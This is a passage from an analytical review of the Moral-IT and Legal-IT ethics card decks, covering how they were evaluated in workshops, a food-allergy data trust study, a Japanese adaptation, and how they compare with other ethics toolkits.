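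The researchers who designed the cards also ran the workshops and analysed the transcripts, so they were judging their own tool. Sixteen of the twenty participants were colleagues of the others in their group, which probably made conversation easier, and a team of strangers or rivals might find the cards less helpful. Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the workshops, but the researchers left the answers out of the paper to concentrate on the discussions. Those answers might have shown whether anyone's views had changed.

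The paper's conclusion is more careful than its opening. It says that the deck showed "practical potential", and that future work should confirm its value as an ethics by design tool by using it throughout a product's development. The paper also suggests using the cards to review finished prototypes and learn from what went well or badly.

### The 2018 sessions and what became of the designs

Urquhart and Craigon do not name the four academic projects, but their descriptions closely match four in Horizon's Services Campaign, a research programme on sharing personal data with digital services. These are Memory Machine, In My Seat (the bus app), Hybrid Gifting and Panopticon (the game tracking). Horizon announced in March 2018 that the pair would run workshops with these teams, using both decks. If the match is correct, they tested the cards on people in their own institute's research programme,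 who had some reason to judge the cards favourably.

In August 2018 the pair reported on sessions with three of the teams, all except Hybrid Gifting, in Horizon's *Privacy, Law & Ethical Cross Cutting Theme update*. Groups followed much the same steps as on the board, using cards from both decks. Participants enjoyed the cards and found them helpful, according to the update, which gives no figures or quotations. Urquhart and a colleague, Martin Flintham, also used the cards in a workshop on connected devices in universities. The pair planned to submit a paper to the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, which published the 2021 evaluation, so that evaluation probably covers at least some of these sessions.

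When the campaign ended, Horizon wrote that the cards had "helped us identify and embed safeguards into the new technologies". It did not name any safeguard that came from the cards. The history of two of the projects suggests that other influences mattered at least as much.

The bus app group had named user-generated content as its main risk. The project team meant to include such content, but according to Horizon the bus operators did not want their service associated with information they couldn't control. Horizon's *Memory Machine (MeMa) 3.0* explains that in the version five people tested, passengers read facts about the campus written by the researchers, which largely removed the risk. The only recorded reason for the change is the operators' objection. *MeMa 3.0* describes three design workshops in its account of the project and doesn't mention the cards.

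Panopticon filmed visitors at a videogame museum and used computer vision to estimate their emotions. Horizon later acknowledged that the tracking had produced a large amount of unnecessary and "very invasive" data. Public misunderstanding was therefore only part of the problem, because the system also collected too much data. The team responded with a physical token that visitors could choose to use and then give back to the museum if they agreed to share their data. This safeguard resembles the user control that the game-tracking group discussed. Horizon does not say whether the idea for the token came from the card session, or whether the filming took place before that session.

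### No separate evaluation of the Legal-IT deck

No one appears to have published an evaluation of the Legal-IT deck on its own. The August 2018 update comes closest, but it does not separate the effects of the two decks. Both of the cards it quotes are from the Moral-IT deck, as is every card listed in the appendix to the 2021 paper. The published results of the workshops show no sign that the Legal-IT cards were used.

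The findings about the Moral-IT deck don't show whether cards that restate legal duties work. An open question can be useful if it starts a good argument, and the gift group benefited from Privacy in Public even though they read it loosely. But a card that restates a legal duty has to give designers a correct understanding of what the law requires. To test that, researchers would need to compare the designers' understanding with a lawyer's, and nobody seems to have done so.

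## Later uses, adaptations and standing among ethics tools

The most detailed account of the Moral-IT deck in use after the five workshops comes from a study of data sharing in the food supply chain, which Craigon worked on with ten researchers from four other universities and a company. Two papers describe the same online card workshop, held in December 2020. *Ethics by design* (Craigon, Sacks and colleagues, 2022) presents the work as an example of responsible research and innovation. *Speculative methods for exploring data ethics in food systems* (Jacobs, Sacks and colleagues, June 2025) explains the procedure more fully.

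### An imagined data trust for food allergies

A farmer, a flour mill, a bakery and a supermarket hold data that could help one another, but each has commercial reasons to keep its data private. In a data trust, members let a trusted body manage access to their data under agreed rules. The researchers first met in February 2020 to discuss the ethics of such sharing, including the unintended effects of AI. They found that people from different disciplines understood the same ethical terms differently, so they chose one concrete example, a system that tracks allergens from the farm to the shop.

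They then used design fiction, which means making objects from an imagined future so that people can discuss it as if it were real. Each member wrote a short description of how the trust might work, and the group combined these into one world. In that world companies keep their own data, an independent board oversees access, and AI helps to share the data and predict contamination. The researchers had seven ideas for props and chose four by a blind vote:

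- **Minutes of a board meeting.** The board discusses a request for data on fruit picking that could identify individual workers. It also wants more information about an allergy app, Allert, that could pass health data to a fitness company.
- **A website for Allert.** Users set their sensitivity to 14 allergens and scan a barcode, and the app estimates the risk of a reaction.
- **Three minutes of a documentary.** The system reports gluten contamination at a small mill, and supermarkets blacklist a bakery that used the mill's ingredients. The mill's founder says that there was no gluten and that the data or the prediction was wrong.
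- **Packaging for a ready-meal lasagne.** An internet-connected label shows the meal's environmental footprint, where the customer's money goes and the allergen risk. In the end it tells the customer to throw the meal away because of a recall.

The people who assessed the props were new to the project and included experts in technology ethics, food systems and supply chains. They worked in three sub-groups, but neither paper gives the total number. After an open discussion, they browsed a digital version of the deck and chose one card for a benefit and one for a harm of each prop. Each sub-group then picked the three to five most important benefits and harms of the whole data trust. The combined selection looked like this:

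| Benefits | Both benefit and harm | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Safety | Trust | Trustworthiness |
| Wellbeing | Power Asymmetry | Fairness and Justice |
| Consumer Protection | Participation | Overt Bias and Prejudice |
| Duty of Care | Meaningful Transparency | Liability |
| Due Process | Legibility and Comprehension | Taking Responsibilities |
| Privacy ace (amazement at a new technology) | Accessibility | Special Categories of Data |
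| | User Empowerment and Negotiability | Resilience and Low Redundancy |

The main benefit is that better warnings would make people with allergies safer. Much of the harm would fall on others, such as a small mill that loses its customers because of a false alarm. Participants disagreed about whether open data would help small producers challenge large ones or reinforce the existing imbalance of power. They also worried that "blind trust" in the system might lead people to stop being careful.

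### What the cards added to the props

The props gave the experts a product to argue about, and the cards let them discuss four very different objects in the same terms. Having to choose also brought out disagreements. The middle column is probably the most useful result, because it lists principles that could count for or against the system depending on how it is built.

It is harder to say how much of this depended on the cards, because the study had no group that discussed the props without them. The researchers had also built themes such as bias, accountability and data quality into the props, so it isn't surprising that participants chose cards on bias and responsibility.

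One of the best objections seems to have arisen without help from the cards. As soon as participants saw the packaging, they asked about the power it would need and the waste from putting a screen on every packet. But the combined selection includes neither the Sustainability and E-Waste card nor the Environmental Protection card, so the summary leaves out a good practical objection. This may be because the last step concerned the whole trust.

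The experts also had little information. When the facilitators asked what they had learned about the data trust from the props, a common answer was "not enough". They couldn't see what the AI was doing either. Craigon and colleagues count the AI's hidden workings as a strength, because ordinary users can't see them in real products, but they concede that it may be difficult to turn the issues people raised into steps for developing AI. I would give that difficulty more weight than they do.

 

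The questions on the cards are about "your technology", but these experts had neither built the system nor seen its design, so they could not answer the Meaningful Transparency card's question about why it acted as it did. The session was therefore better at producing questions for a future designer or regulator than requirements for an engineer. Participants discussed safeguards and obstacles, but neither paper lists them. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not settle conflicts such as the one between privacy and transparency, and they want a wider range of people to take part in future.

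### The Japanese edition

A team at Osaka University translated and redesigned the deck for Japan. *ELSI Note 37* (Shikano, Higo and colleagues, 2024) describes the new edition and how to run a workshop with it. ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social issues. Neither Urquhart nor Craigon co-wrote the note, so this is a clear case of others adopting the deck.

The team began with the English cards. Between July 2021 and March 2022, members of the university's ELSI centre used them to assess a soft electric vehicle, quantum computers and an AI system for online job interviews. In December 2022 employees of Mercari, an online marketplace company, assessed a flying version of the vehicle in two sessions.

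The Osaka team wanted people without specialist knowledge to understand each card on first reading. They put the questions into plain Japanese and kept the English title beside the Japanese one for specialists. They commissioned new drawings because the original pictures did not always match the ideas. They also removed the playing-card symbols, redesigned the board and wrote a one-page guide. The first release had 48 question cards and left out the aces and narrative cards.

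Some ideas were hard to draw, so the designer and the team revised the pictures for Integrity and for Overt Bias and Prejudice many times. The team says this also improved the cards' wording. They considered replacing the questions with statements but kept the questions, partly because of feedback from students who tried the cards in class.

The Osaka procedure also changes the order of work. Participants first go through the cards alone, pick out the relevant ones and list the people the technology might affect. They then form groups and name the most important value or risk on the board. Unlike the original order, this lets the cards influence the choice of main risk.

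Another addition is role-play, in which each group takes the position of one party, such as a developer, a manager or a user. The organiser can also tell a group to be favourable or hostile. The groups then compare their boards. This should produce a wider range of concerns than a single group would, but it doesn't replace involving the people being played. Designers in the 2015 workshops imagined users over 65 as frail and forgetful, and role-play could easily repeat that mistake.

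From experience, the team recommends groups of three and a facilitator who keeps time. They warn that participants often treat a finished board as the goal, although comparing boards matters more. They also found the deck awkward for technologies outside computing, because so many cards concern personal data and reflect European data protection law. Their solution is to write new cards.

The team has used the cards in university teaching on AI staff appraisal and cultured food, and in company training on generative AI. They concluded that the deck was useful, but the note contains no measurements of what participants learned or changed.

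### Recording how people use cards

A paper deck leaves little record of which cards people used or why. *Card Mapper* (Darzentas, Velt and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built to collect such data. Urquhart and Craigon co-authored the paper, but its data came from another deck, the Mixed Reality Game Cards, a set of 93 that helps people design games combining physical places with digital content.

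Students on a master's course at Nottingham used the game cards over two years and submitted posters showing their designs and the cards they had used. The researchers entered 113 designs into a database by marking the cards on a picture or scanning them with a phone app. They drew two maps, one linking cards that appeared in the same design and the other linking designs that shared cards.

Seven former students, all with good marks, discussed the maps in a workshop. The teacher and the designer of the game cards gave their views separately. Students had favoured cards on gameplay, such as Scavenger Hunt, and neglected cards on physical conditions, such as the weather. They attributed much of this to the assignment and the software available to them. The teacher noticed that the course had covered some popular ideas only after students handed in their work, and considered teaching those ideas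 earlier.

Designs with very many cards tended to get lower marks, while those with about 10 to 20 generally did well. Weaker students may have added cards without thinking about them, so this doesn't show that using fewer cards improves a design.

Students hardly ever used blank cards, and said they had not felt confident enough to challenge the existing concepts in their coursework. This result matters most for the Moral-IT deck because Urquhart and Craigon rely on blank cards to answer the objection that their deck favours certain values. People may be bolder when nobody is marking them, but the finding suggests that a facilitator should ask what is missing.

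Card Mapper recorded only the cards in the final design, not the ones people rejected, their reasons, or whether they saw a card as an opportunity or a problem. One student chose the Telephony card because her site had a poor phone signal, and she made the unreliable connection part of her game. A count of cards would not show that reasoning. This limitation is more serious for an ethics deck, because a count would treat Meaningful Transparency as the same choice whether a group saw it as a risk or a safeguard.

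### Online decks and a board for benefits

The Nottingham website Cards for Responsibility opened on 3 February 2025 with the Moral-IT deck and two others, one on responsible innovation and one on equality, diversity and inclusion. People can browse the Moral-IT cards on a phone or copy and adapt a ready-made board on Miro, an online whiteboard. This makes the deck practical for teams in different places, as the food workshop had already shown.

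Urquhart and Craigon later added benefits to the board, which makes the assessment more realistic because a team that lists only harms cannot explain why anybody would want the product. But the board has no rule for weighing a benefit to one group against a harm to another. In the food example, people with allergies would gain safety while small producers paid for sensors and bore the losses from false alarms. A long list of benefits could make that arrangement look fairer than it is.

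The makers say people use the cards to train researchers and doctoral students, reflect on current projects and plan research proposals, but they give no figures or results for these uses.

Another version of Horizon's deck, in the University of Southampton's online repository, selects cards for data collection, management, analysis and sharing. This could help a team working on one stage, though each selection still has 30 or more cards. The Power Asymmetry card is in the selections for analysis and sharing but not in those for collection and management. That seems a mistake, since an imbalance of power often begins with the decision to collect data about people.

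### Where the decks stand among ethics methods

Independent researchers have catalogued the decks, though cataloguing does not test them. Chivukula, Li and colleagues collected 63 methods in 2020 and analysed them in *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods* (2023). UXP2's online catalogue, which draws on this work, includes the Moral-IT and Legal-IT decks, so they are probably among the 63.

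In their survey, Chivukula and colleagues classified the central action of 26 methods as evaluating a design, of 20 as framing a problem, of 15 as generating ideas and of only two as building consensus. The Moral-IT deck fits best with the evaluation methods, but its board also requires a group to agree on a ranking, an emphasis on agreement that seems fairly unusual.

The researchers analysed published descriptions and chose not to study how designers use the methods in practice. Inclusion therefore shows that a method has an ethical purpose and usable instructions, but not whether it improves a product.

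### Power inside organisations

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022), a more critical study of AI ethics tools, examined 27 toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists. Many recommended consulting the people a system affects but gave little guidance on how. The toolkits also tended to assume that a product would change once employees noticed and discussed a problem.

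That assumption often fails, because an employee may face a deadline, a manager who disagrees or colleagues who would rather not hear the objection. One set of cards in the study, from the design company IDEO, encourages any team member to call a pause, but Wong and colleagues point out that telling people they have power doesn't give it to them. Only one of the 27 toolkits offered resources for workplace organising.

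The Moral-IT deck was not in their sample, and part of the criticism doesn't fit it, since people can use the cards without writing code and many of the questions are about social effects. The criticism about consultation fits better. The Participation card raises the question of whether and how citizens can take part in decisions about the technology, but neither the card nor the board gives guidance on whom to invite or what influence to give them.

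The Power Asymmetry card can start a good discussion about companies and users, as it did in the food workshop. But its question is about power "in your technology", which directs attention away from the organisation that makes the product. The deck has no obvious question about who can delay a release, who controls the budget for safeguards, or what happens to an employee who objects.

The board does better because its last row is for obstacles, including organisational ones. The industry group's worry about less scrupulous competitors belongs there. The Osaka guide is more specific and suggests checking whether the organisation has the staff and procedures to carry out a safeguard. But the board has no place to record who must act on an obstacle or by when.

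This matters less for a small team that controls its own product, though even that team may depend on others, as the campus bus project did on the bus operators. A team could use a blank card to add a question about who has the authority to approve each safeguard, and invite that person to the session. Managers might commit to a change on the spot, but junior staff might speak less freely in front of them.
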